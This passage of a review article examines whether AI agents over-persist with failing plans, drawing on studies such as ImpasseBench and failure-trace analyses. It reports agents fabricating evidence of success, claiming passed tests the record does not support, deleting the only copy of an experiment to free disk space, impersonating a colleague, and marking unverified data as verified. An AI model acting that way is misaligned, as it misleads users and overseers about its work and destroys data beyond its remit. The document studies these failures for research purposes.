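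Finally, nothing in the record shows the agent that its approach has failed. Staw's students learned that their division was losing money, whereas the searches about the organising committee keep returning new documents that don't lead to the curator. One or two more of these searches could be a sensible use of a budget of 12, but using the whole budget without ever looking for the curator is harder to defend.

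### Staying with a half-full net

A fishing game measures how long a player stays with a goal more exactly, because researchers can calculate when the player should give it up. Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024) designed the game for people in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*. In each round, the player sees how much crab, octopus and fish is on offer and adds one of them to a net. The net can hold only one kind, so switching means throwing away everything in it. A full net earns a point. The offers change gradually but sometimes jump, and the number of rounds is fixed.

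Suppose a net has room for 33 units and already holds 20 of crab. If each round offers 5 units of crab or 7 of octopus, the player needs three more rounds to fill the net with crab and five to fill it with octopus, so staying with crab is better. If the crab offer falls to 1, staying takes 13 rounds, and the player should throw away the 20 units and start again with octopus.

Real offers keep changing, so Holton and colleagues used a program that simulates how the offers might develop and estimates which choice would fill a net soonest. The program assigns each decision a value of abandonment, which is positive when leaving is the better choice. A player's indifference point is the value at which they are equally likely to leave or stay, and for an ideal player it is zero. A player with a positive indifference point leaves only once leaving is substantially better, and one with a negative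 indifference point tends to leave while staying is still better.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, turned the game into text and had five models each play 40 games of 300 rounds. The table gives averages. Its last column shows how often players chose the best alternative when they left a net while a better offer was available.

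| Player | Indifference point | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 | 36.7 | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Too few switches | Not reported | Too few switches |
| Centaur | −1.68 | 20.1 | 82% |

People, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 all stayed too long. GPT-5 was significantly more persistent than people, while the other two models were not clearly different from them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an extreme case, abandoning its first choice in only 10 of 40 games, and only once in each. The game shuffled the order of the offers in every round, so the model was not just picking whichever option came first.

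Centaur left too early and filled about half as many nets, although it was trained on people's choices in psychology experiments and might therefore have persisted as people do. Its early exits are probably not a sign that it is good at cutting its losses, because it often gave answers that were not among the options and chose poorly after leaving. Erratic play can look like a readiness to quit, since a player who picked one of the three animals at random would abandon the current net in two rounds out of three, whatever the offers were.

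A model can also score like people on one measure but behave differently. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people but filled fewer nets, partly because it was worse at choosing what to switch to. Gemini 2.5 Pro resembled people on all three measures, but Molinaro and colleagues could not rule out that it had trained on the data Holton and colleagues had published.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive in the study's main task, which suggests that its persistence had little to do with protecting a net. In that task, players choose which of six potions to brew and try to discover the recipe, with no penalty for switching potions. The model chose the same potion as in the previous trial 93% of the time, compared with 54% for people, although it got the recipe right in only 7% of trials. In all 50 runs, it chose the first potion on the list most often. Newer models have since replaced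 most of those in the study, so their individual scores matter less than the variety of reasons for them.

### Which effects deserve the name

Whether these are sunk-cost effects depends partly on the definition. *Motivational Reasons for Biased Decisions* uses Arkes and Blumer's broad definition, a tendency to continue something after putting money, effort or time into it. Both the search agents that stayed with a dead end and the players that stayed with a net would meet it, but so would an agent that continued because of an instruction or a repeated keyword. Under a narrower definition, in which the past investment itself must cause the persistence, neither experiment has yet shown a sunk-cost effect.

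In the fishing game, the contents of the net are not a sunk cost as long as the player stays, because they shorten the work that remains. The simulation already accounts for this, so a positive indifference point shows over-persistence, but not that past effort causes it. Two players might each have 20 units of crab, one after two lucky rounds and the other after ten poor ones. If past effort matters in itself, the player who needed ten rounds should be more reluctant to leave, even when both face the same offers. Comparing players like these would separate the effect of effort from the effect of progress.

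Even people's persistence in this game may not come from weighing what they have spent. Holton and colleagues found that people became more reluctant to leave as the net filled, and lost interest in attractive alternatives faster than they lost sensitivity to a fall in the current offer. In a separate memory test, people were better at recalling where the picture of their current animal had appeared, and those with the strongest advantage tended to persist longest. Holton and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal narrows people's attention to it, so they partly overlook better options.

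*Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* explains the sunk cost effect by noting that larger sunk costs lead to stronger escalation. If the search agents were showing this effect, they should become less likely to switch as they do more work. Qwen3-Next's switch rate had already fallen sharply after two steps, which is a trivial investment, and the other models showed smaller decreases or none between 2 and 10 steps. The agents seem more likely to be continuing in the direction set by a short record than to be growing more reluctant to waste effort. This evidence is not decisive, because larger costs did not always produce larger effects in people either, as with the theatre tickets.

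The story experiment in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* came closer to varying only the past investment, and it found no effect. In the search experiment, the dead-end record changed the agent's information, vocabulary and most obvious next step as well as its past effort. A better test would give every agent the same documents about Kalvane and Meridian Analytics. Some agents would receive them in a single result and others would find them through ten separate searches, with neutral text added to make the two records equally long. If the agents that had searched ten times were less willing to change direction, the past effort itself would be the likely cause, and the result could be called a sunk-cost effect. Without such a test, it is more accurate to say that a dead-end record makes some agents less likely to switch.

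## Agents given tasks they cannot finish

Some tasks can't be finished whatever approach an agent tries, and it should hand them back instead of trying another. *Knowing When to Stop* tests whether coding agents do this. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes solvable software repair tasks and breaks the environment around them. When the agents needed outside help, nearly all of them saw enough evidence to recognize this within a few steps, but about a third of the runs continued until the budget ran out.

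### Twelve ways to block a repair

The researchers chose 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects and created twelve faults in four groups. The sandbox in the table is the isolated environment where the agent runs its commands.

| Group | Faults | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | Read-only file system; no space to write; unreadable source code; source code the agent may not change; missing software package; sandbox lost early | Check for a way around, then ask for help |
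| Limits on testing | Unreadable tests; damaged Python installation; sandbox lost after an edit | Save useful changes and say that they are untested |
| Temporary faults | One failed call to the version-control system; two failed calls to the sandbox | Try again |
| Task mismatch | The reported bug is already absent | Check, then report the mismatch |

Eight models attempted the tasks with no fault and with each applicable fault, both with and without a tool for requesting help, producing 19,371 trajectories. The limit of 80 steps per run rarely cut off normal work, since 98.5% of runs with no fault or a temporary fault finished within it.

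An agent fails if it asks for help at the first error when the fault is temporary, or never asks when the barrier is persistent. To tell these mistakes apart, the researchers wrote a "blocker card" for each fault, listing the evidence that should show whether it was temporary or persistent, and hid the card from the agent. A program then compared the card with the agent's commands and their results.

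For most of the faults, the evidence is sufficient at the first step by which three conditions hold:

1. The expected failure has occurred often enough in a row.
2. Some output has revealed the cause.
3. If the card requires an attempted remedy, that remedy has failed.

One explicit error is enough to show that a file system is read-only. It takes three failed calls in a row to show that a sandbox is lost, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice and then clears. For a missing package, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it.

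In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a program whose source code belonged to the system's administrator. By step 13 it had enough evidence to conclude that it could not change the code without help, yet it made 67 more tool calls and ran out of budget. Stopping at step 12, before the evidence was complete, would have counted as premature. One cannot judge from the number of steps alone whether an agent stopped too early or too late, because the evidence arrives at different times in different runs.

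The card does not prove that a repair is impossible. *Knowing When to Stop* also describes a later experiment on other tasks. Under five of the six persistent barriers, no agent fixed the bug until the researchers had restored the environment. Under the sixth, a missing package, agents without reminders fixed the bug in 46 of the 90 runs with known results, and none of them asked for help. They could still edit the code but not run all of it. Some of the work that ImpasseBench counts as over-persistence may therefore have been useful, but missing packages account for only 6% of the runs on persistent barriers.

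### What agents did with the evidence

Without the special tool, agents gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs on persistent barriers. On average they had it after 7.5 steps and then made another 38.9 tool calls. Only about a fifth of runs ended within ten steps of that point.

The paper reports that 33.5% of the 4,344 runs on persistent barriers without the tool used up the budget. The share was 34.0% among the 4,271 of these runs where both the run and its counterpart with the tool gathered sufficient evidence. The second figure is the right baseline for measuring what the tool changed.

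Some agents also made unsafe requests while they were blocked. Every unsafe request that the researchers detected on persistent barriers came after the agent had sufficient evidence.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, found a similar gap in a wider range of office and personal tasks. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and decline or ask a question in the other. In some pairs, the reason to hold back appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly went ahead in these pairs, they had already seen that reason in a tool's output. The pairs also penalise excessive caution, because an agent that always declines fails one task in every pair. The best of 17 models handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

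The agents therefore rarely had trouble finding the evidence, but it is less clear whether they understood what it implied. A program that matches error messages can show that the necessary facts were in the agent's history, but not that the model put them together and concluded that it was stuck.

When the sandbox was lost early, 79% of Kimi K2.5's later calls exactly repeated calls it had made since the evidence became sufficient, compared with 6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Haiku continued just as long as Kimi but changed its commands, which does not necessarily mean it changed its strategy.

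### An explicit way to ask for help

The special tool ends the run and files a ticket that describes the problem, what the agent tried and what help it needs. Agents with the tool were also told to use it for persistent problems they could not solve themselves. In the matched runs, budget exhaustion fell from 34.0% to 6.7%, and the average number of calls agents made after they had sufficient evidence fell from 38.9 to 17.5. Agents with the tool did not get that evidence any sooner, so the difference was in how they responded to it.

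| Model | Repaired with no fault | Budget used up without the tool | Budget used up with the tool | Filed a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 71% | 0% | 0% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 41% | Under 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66% | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% | 90% | 26% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 57% | 87% | 14% | 82% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 51% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 49% |
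| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 43% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 20% |

The first column shows repairs without the tool, and the last three show runs on persistent barriers. The models at the top and bottom of the table almost never used up the budget, so persistence did not simply rise or fall with coding ability. The two Qwen models usually ended a blocked run by declaring the task complete but untested. They stopped in reasonable time but often didn't ask for help they needed.

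The tool also caused some agents to stop too early. When the sandbox failed twice and then recovered, ten of the 816 runs with the tool handed the task back, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. All ten failed the tests because they delivered no repair. In each, the first error came from the agent's file editor. Terra and Kimi had 14 other runs that began with the same error but continued, and eight of these passed, so some of the ten would probably have succeeded if they had continued. This loss is small compared with the reduction in budget exhaustion, but it would matter more in a workplace where temporary faults are common and persistent ones are rare.

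The tool for handing off blocked tasks did little when the reported bug was already absent, since it does not help an agent that has not noticed there is nothing to fix. The right response in these cases is to leave the code alone and report the mismatch, which agents did in 10.7% of runs without the tool. With the tool, they responded acceptably in 11.5% of runs, even though asking for help also counted as acceptable.

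### Reminders from a monitor

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely used the tool, so the researchers tested a second aid on that model alone, a monitor added to the scaffold. The monitor checked for combinations of errors that suggested a lasting problem with a file. When it found one, it listed the relevant errors and attempts for the agent, prompted it to consider what work was still possible, and supplied a partly completed ticket. The agent could still continue.

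The test used 102 new tasks and the five persistent barriers other than a missing package. The agent had the escalation tool whether or not the monitor sent reminders. If the agent asked for help, a script repaired the environment once, and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

| Outcome, out of 510 runs | Without reminders | With reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asked for help | 83 (16.3%) | 217 (42.5%) |
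| Bug fixed in the end | 39 (7.6%) | 111 (21.8%) |

The gain came from agents asking for help more often. Once the environment had been restored, agents in both groups fixed the bug about half the time (39 of 83 and 111 of 217). Repairs rose most, from 2 to 43 out of 102, when the agent could read the source code but not change it. They fell from 32 to 26 when the sandbox was lost early, a failure for which this monitor sent no reminders.

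These results assume that help arrives immediately and always works. A real request might wait for hours or go to someone who cannot grant it. The experiment also does not separate the effect of the reminder from that of the partly completed ticket. The tested model rarely used up its budget, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that do. On tasks with no fault, the monitor never sent a reminder. The agent solved 50.3% of these tasks with the monitor's messages disabled and 49.0% with them enabled. That difference is not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to meet the standard the researchers had set for ruling out harm.

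### What the reports left out

A person who takes over a blocked task needs to know what the agent has already done. GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as a judge, rated 3,149 tickets from the main experiment and found that 74.1% gave the recipient enough information to begin. Almost all fully described the problem, the help needed and the conditions for resuming work. But 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress, including what it had changed, what was left to do and whether it had tested anything.

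The models that asked for help most often did not always write the best tickets. Kimi K2.5 filed one in 82% of its runs on persistent barriers, but only 53% of its tickets were sufficient. Qwen3-Coder 30B seldom filed one, but 87% of its tickets were sufficient. The judge was Terra, and it gave its highest rating, 92%, to tickets that Terra had written. It did not know which model had written each ticket, but it could still have preferred its own style. The researchers have not compared its ratings with people's.

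The ratings measure whether a ticket is informative, not whether it is true. In the runs with no fault or a lasting one, agents declaring a task complete also claimed 5,674 times that their work had passed its tests. The researchers' audit supported 37 of these claims, contradicted 17 and left 5,620 unresolved, so the share of false claims could be anywhere from 0.3% to 99%. The audit confirms the statement in the paper's abstract that agents claim success the record does not support, but it cannot show how often they do so.

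### Did the agents need permission to stop?

Agents without the escalation tool could still stop honestly by ending the run, marking the work as untested and explaining why. The GPT-5.6 and Qwen models regularly did so, while Haiku and Kimi almost never did. The tool's large effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that agents persist because no one has told them that stopping is acceptable.

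That exit required calling a tool named "task_complete", which was awkward for an agent that had been unable to change any code. The escalation tool let such an agent describe its situation accurately. It also came with an instruction about when to use it, which hinted that some problems might be impossible to solve from inside the environment. The improvement could be due to the permission, the instruction, the hint or the more suitable exit. Separating these explanations would require giving some agents the tool without the instruction, and others only a sentence saying that an unfinished task is acceptable.

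Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, came closer to testing permission to quit by itself. They gave 12 models 144 high-stakes scenarios with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and medical records, and left out details that the agent needed to act safely. One version of the prompt didn't mention quitting. A second allowed the agent to quit at any time. A third required it to quit in certain situations, for example if it needed more information to act safely. Agents could always end a run by giving a final answer, so the second version added hardly anything except permission.

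Another language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On its own, the option to quit raised average safety by 0.17 points, and the explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Average helpfulness fell by only 0.03 points with the explicit instructions, though GPT-4o's fell by 0.31.

Quitting rates varied widely between models. With only the option to quit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o quit in 30–34% of scenarios, but seven of the 12 models quit in fewer than 3%. With explicit instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet quit in 72% of scenarios and Llama 3.1 8B in none. The option alone was therefore enough to change some models' behaviour, while others needed explicit instructions or responded to neither. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, so this pattern matters more than the individual scores.

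This is only indirect evidence about failing plans. The agents had reason to quit because acting might cause harm, not because their work was getting nowhere. An agent that quits before taking any risky action automatically gets the highest safety score. Bonagiri and colleagues tested only risky scenarios, so their study does not measure how often the same instructions would make an agent abandon a task it could safely finish.

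Agents do not always stop when a task is impossible, even when the prompt tells them to. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made 1,036 tasks impossible by removing tools that every successful run had used. People who checked a sample judged about 95% of the tasks to be impossible. The prompt told agents to check whether they had the tools they needed, to reply "STOP" if they did not, and not to answer from their own knowledge. The nine models failed to stop on between 23.5% and 73.9% of the tasks, averaged across four task collections.

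But much of this was probably not persistence, because the agents didn't spend dozens of steps on a failing plan. Cheng and colleagues count the impossible tasks that each model supposedly completed correctly, and these counts match the counts of failures to stop. They checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the agent had ignored an instruction and given an answer without calling any of the required tools.

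The escalation tool also changes what an agent can gain by stopping. If an agent treats further steps as free and sees no value in handing back an unfinished task, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of success justifies another attempt. Stopping becomes much more valuable if asking for help might get the environment repaired and the task finished. An agent that weighed its options perfectly would then stop sooner, even if it treated past effort the same way as before. Its persistence without the tool was still excessive for the user, who pays for the steps and waits for the result.

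The tool's success therefore does not explain why agents persisted without it. They may have learned to keep going from training that rewards finished tasks, or they may have been reluctant to waste past effort until the tool gave them an easy way to stop. Either explanation would fit the results. ImpasseBench did not vary how much work an agent had done before it met the same barrier, so it cannot show whether sunk costs played any part.

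## What records of failed runs show

ImpasseBench planted the fault that blocked each agent, so the researchers knew what the agent should have done. Most failures have no planted cause, so researchers study them by working backwards from the record of a failed run to find where it went wrong and how long the agent carried on afterwards.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line. It draws on 1,794 runs, 1,184 of which failed, by seven models in three scaffolds. The runs covered 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose tasks include setting up a shared folder with the right access permissions. The models, among them GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so the paper's rates may not hold for newer agents.

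### When a run is lost

A language model drafted labels for each failed run, and two people checked them against the full record. The labels mark three steps:

- the decisive error, which is the mistake that led to the eventual failure and is not always the first mistake
- lock-in, after which the agent never returned to a workable path
- the first visible sign, which is the first output that reveals the failure.

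The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16. Although the first two medians are five steps apart, the median gap between the decisive error and lock-in within a single run was only one step, so agents usually had fewer than five steps to save a run. In 39% of the failed runs there was no gap, while 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

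In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes Git tracks. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository. The command printed nothing, and GPT-5 treated this as success, although it was still in the wrong folder. Zhao and colleagues place lock-in at step 6. The agent then wrote every page of the site in the wrong folder, and no error appeared until step 23, when Git reported that there was no repository there.

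This agent's mistake was that it never checked where it was. It wasted a great deal of work, but the steps before step 23 were not over-persistence, because it had not ignored any warning by then.

Lock-in is also judged in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues call a run "empirically unrecoverable" whenever the agent did not recover, even if it could have. The website's pages still existed at step 23, and copying them into the right folder might have been enough.

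Recognising a lost run while it is still going is much harder. Zhao and colleagues gave a separate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the opening parts of 600 runs, half of them failures, and asked whether each run was already past lock-in. Its positive answers were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the lost runs when given just the task name, and 28.8% when also given the main requirements. It flagged fewer than 9% of the failures before lock-in. An agent that continues after lock-in may therefore be missing something that an outside reader of the same record would usually miss too.

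### What agents do after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues sorted the failed runs by what the agent spent most of its remaining steps doing.

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median further steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped or declared failure soon | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repaired the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Repeated essentially the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
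| Ran checks that could not change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claimed success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

Repairing the wrong problem and repeating the same approach account for 39% of the failed runs but 68% of the steps after lock-in, because agents continued them for longer than other failures.

Some agents notice a failure but misdiagnose it. They try one plausible fix after another without questioning the diagnosis, as the invoice agent did with the rounding function. This need not involve attachment to past work. The false diagnosis is enough to explain the repeated edits, since they would have been sensible if the function had been at fault.

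The causes of the decisive errors also suggest that failures start more often from mistaken beliefs than from stubbornness. The most common cause, in 30.7% of failed runs, was an assumption that the agent had not checked. Only 4.1% of the decisive errors came from continuing despite evidence against an assumption. Disregarding evidence may still do a lot to prolong a failure.

Fabrication is more common than it appears from the table, because agents often combined it with other behaviour. It appeared in 26% of the failed runs, and in 84% of those cases it began at or after lock-in. A user who reads only the final message may mistake such a run for a success.

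The figures may understate how long agents persist because Zhao and colleagues left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally. Agents that never stop on their own are especially likely to time out.

Unlike many studies of failure, this one also includes 610 successful runs. In 71% of them, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but 92% of the successful agents responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of the failed agents before lock-in.

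Part of that difference arises because a successful run has no lock-in, so the agent has the whole run to respond, while half of the failed agents had about 12 steps or fewer. The same caution applies to the length of recoveries, which had a median of 5 steps in successful runs and 12 in failed ones, because an unsuccessful recovery can continue until the run ends, while a successful one stops when the agent gets back on track.

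### Contrary evidence that agents pass over

Persistence looks more like a mistake when the agent already has evidence against its plan. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents divide a task between them. Most of the tasks were to research a question and answer it. For each run, they identified the earliest fault that led to the failure and checked whether anything in the record before the failure contradicted that fault.

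In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained contrary evidence before the failure. In 60 of those 68 (88%), either an agent received the evidence but none ever mentioned it (41 runs), or an agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged (19 runs). In one run, for example, an agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that their distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

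The 19 runs in which the agent mentioned a contrary result and continued resemble human escalation more closely than the 41 in which it never mentioned one, because an agent that doesn't mention a result may not have registered it. Even when an agent in a multi-agent system notices a problem, a different agent may decide what to do next.

Agents or their tools flagged something wrong in 29 runs, and agents responded in some way in 34, usually by trying again or making a new plan. None of these responses removed the error completely. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had led to the loop, and the loop came back in another form.

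This finding is less damning than it sounds, because Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs. If an agent had fully corrected an error, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. If the run had still failed for another reason, the corrected error would not have been counted as the cause. The study therefore shows what unsuccessful corrections look like, but not how often agents correct themselves successfully or how often successful agents ignore contrary evidence.

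The labels also need checking. Claude read and labelled every run, and the researchers have not yet compared its labels of evidence and responses with human labels. They did compare its labels for the location of the fault with existing human labels in 88 runs, and the two were within one step of each other in 59% of those runs. Some disagreement is expected because the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, while Claude's mark the step where the error began.

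Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run from another collection, in which an agent at a simulated software company persisted by waiting. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and waited for Alex to reply. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting. The agent had put almost no effort into this plan, so a reluctance to waste past effort is a poor explanation for its persistence. It kept waiting because it believed it had asked the right person and never checked.

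### How often agents catch their first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem of hindsight with a stricter definition of a mistake. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time. Their 2,518 runs cover software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Like Zhao and colleagues, they took Terminal-Bench runs from existing collections, so the two samples may overlap.

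Agents went on to solve the task after their first mistake in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, they showed no sign of noticing the mistake. When they did notice, it was usually because the environment had returned an error message. They caught the mistake without such a message in only about one run in seven.

Agents often noticed a mistake but failed to correct it. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. In software repair, they overlooked it in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since software tests show when something is wrong and confirm when it has been fixed. The tasks may also differ in difficulty, so the comparison does not prove this explanation. It does suggest that some agents persist with an approach they know has failed because they cannot tell whether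 a new one is better.

The researchers used two models to classify 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs. Faulty actions made up 45.1% and faulty planning 24.0%. The most common mistake was a strategy that could not solve the task. Invalid commands and repeated actions were also common, but about two-thirds of faulty actions were consequences of an earlier mistake. A repeated command may thus result from a false belief formed several steps earlier. The exact ranking is uncertain because the two models' classifications matched fairly well for broad families of mistakes but poorly for individual types.

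Rahman and colleagues conclude that one error makes the next far more likely. In terminal tasks, agents got 5.3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 58.1% wrong after an incorrect one. In software repair, the figures were 3.0% and 40.4%.

Differences between runs could produce much the same pattern even if no error affected any later step. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of being wrong in nine runs out of ten, and a 60% chance in the tenth, where the task is too hard for the agent. Across all the runs, about 3.5% of the steps after a correct step would be wrong, compared with about 52% of those after a wrong step, because most wrong steps come from the hard task. In the actual runs, differences between runs and errors carrying over probably both contribute. The classifiers judged 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to be fresh, compared with 39% in the last third, which supports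 at least some carrying over.

In about 43% of the failed runs, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. It makes little sense to ask at which step the agent should have abandoned its plan in these runs, and any step an observer picks will probably look obvious only in retrospect.

Continuing a run can also cause damage, in addition to using computing time. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, three-quarters of them irreversible, in an audit that included runs scored as successes. Many occurred late in long runs, when agents deleted files or freed other resources to keep working. One agent ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, then completed the project. The remaining cost *C* used to decide whether to continue should include such damage, which a limit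 on steps does not measure.

### Loops and poor exploration

Repeating an action is a clear mistake when nothing could change the result. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models in simulated worlds whose rules they had to discover. In one, the agent must turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only when certain others are on or off. The rules stay the same throughout a run, and a failed attempt returns only a general failure message.

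Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a newer Google model than the one in Zhao and colleagues' study, did best of the models, succeeding in 44% of its attempts at the lights task, compared with 82% for people. The researchers read 47 of the model's failed runs and found four kinds of problem, often more than one in the same run.

| Problem | Failed runs, out of 47 |
|---|---|
| Poor exploration of the possible rules | 38 |
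| Failure to use information already gathered | 27 |
| Repeating invalid actions despite negative feedback | 13 |
| Poor planning | 2 |

This environment is deterministic, so pressing the same light again while the others are unchanged is certain to fail. The 13 runs are therefore a better example of over-persistence than most long repairs, provided the agent had seen enough to realise that the rules were fixed.

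Poor exploration was almost three times as common, and it can keep an agent on a failing plan without any exact repetition. Suppose a light works only when the second light is on and the first is off. An agent that turns on the second light and then succeeds may conclude that only the second light matters. It will have no explanation when the same method fails after the first light has come on. To find the real rule, it would have had to vary one light at a time.

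When told the rules, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 and several other models completed every lights task. They could evidently carry out a suitable plan with that information, so their earlier failures do not show a general inability to abandon a bad plan. Without the rules, extra steps helped most models very little after an initial period of exploration.

Models that looped more also succeeded less. Xu and colleagues measured looping as the share of an agent's actions that immediately repeated the previous one in the same state without making progress. The correlation does not show how much looping reduced success, since a weak model may both loop more and fail for other reasons.

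The prompt may have encouraged repetition because it included earlier actions and their results but left out the model's earlier reasoning. An agent could see that it had pressed a light but not which idea it had been testing, so it would have to work that out again at each step.

Keeping a shorter history seemed to help in another of the simulated worlds, where agents had to install compatible versions of software packages. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 65.8% of attempts when it could see up to 200 past turns, 70.0% with 150, 76.7% with 100 and 70.8% with 50. However, the stated limit for these runs was 120 steps. If that limit applied here, the agent could see its whole history with either 150 or 200 turns, so the four-point gap between those settings must be due to chance. The rise to 76.7% is then only modest evidence that old turns hurt performance.

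*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that distinguishes long tasks from long runs by defining a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it. Finding and buying a pair of headphones online might take eight. An agent that spends 50 actions on such a purchase is failing repeatedly at a short task, and its long record is little evidence of how it would handle a project that needs 50 actions.

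The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 on web, operating-system, database and robotic tasks. Success fell sharply once a task combined more than a few parts, though the number of parts at which this happened varied between the four areas. A model classified the failures into seven categories, and its labels agreed well with one person's on a sample of 40. Problems that arose during the work, such as planning errors and accumulated mistakes, made up 72.5% of the failures, and the rest reflected limits of the agent's design, such as lost memories and false assumptions.

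Loops are spread across these categories, so the totals do not give a count of them. An agent that keeps clicking a button that has already failed belongs under accumulated mistakes, while a robot that keeps dropping a block because it does not look again belongs under problems with the environment. The false-assumptions category includes both endless repetition and stopping too early. Agents may well repeat themselves for reasons this varied, but the totals cannot be used to tell whether over-persistence or premature stopping is the bigger problem.

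Loops also occur outside benchmarks. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an incident in OpenClaw, a system of agents that handle email, in which someone induced two agents to message each other indefinitely. The agents had no check to end the exchange. Because each message gave the other agent a reason to reply, the loop could continue even if neither agent was committed to a plan.

### Giving up too soon

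Agents also abandon approaches that are working. In a run from Zhao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder. It first tried using sudo, a program that runs a command with an administrator's rights, and learned that sudo was not installed. It then ran a command to create the folder without sudo and, if that succeeded, to create a group of users with sudo. It again got an error that sudo could not be found.

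Gemini concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder and created it somewhere else, which failed the task. But the computer would have looked for sudo the second time only if it had already created the folder, so the error message was evidence that the first half of the command had worked. An agent more reluctant to switch plans might have checked and found the folder in the right place.

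Wang, Wen and colleagues labelled 33 of their 95 runs as repeating steps and 22 as ending prematurely. A run could receive both labels, for instance if an agent repeated the same steps and then gave an answer without checking it. Agents did not cause some of the abrupt endings. In 26 of 58 runs of one system in the original collection, the model provider's content filter caused a crash. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. A researcher who looked only at the ending could easily think the agent had given up and guessed.

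Counting wasted steps makes premature stopping look unimportant. Runs in which the agent stopped soon after lock-in made up 18% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs but only 4% of the wasted steps, because the agent stopped. An agent that gives up too soon loses its chance of success, which a count of steps doesn't measure. Some of these runs might have been recoverable. If an agent quits after an error it could have fixed, its record contains no recovery, so an annotator may judge that the run was already lost.

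### Whether past effort plays a part

None of these studies measures whether the effort already spent made agents persist. A long failed run is also not reliable evidence that persistence is harmful. Hard tasks produce both long runs and failures, so the two go together even if the extra steps are useful. Zhao and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's study of 9,374 coding runs, in which the usual link between length and failure reversed once the researchers controlled for task difficulty. Zhao and colleagues also mention evidence that many successful repairs come from clumsy trial and error, and halfway through, such a run would look very much like a failing one.

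In ordinary records, agents would switch approaches less often as their effort grew even if effort had no influence on them, so this pattern alone can't establish a sunk-cost effect. Suppose that after each failure, half of the agents have a 50% chance of switching and the other half have a 10% chance, however long they have been trying. After the first failure, 30% of the agents switch. Of those that reach a fifth failure with the same approach, only about 13% switch, because nearly all of the agents with a 50% chance have already switched, although no agent's chance of switching has changed.

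Comparing an agent only with itself would avoid this problem, but failures and text accumulate along with effort as a run gets longer, and the remaining budget shrinks. Separating the effects of these factors requires a controlled experiment.

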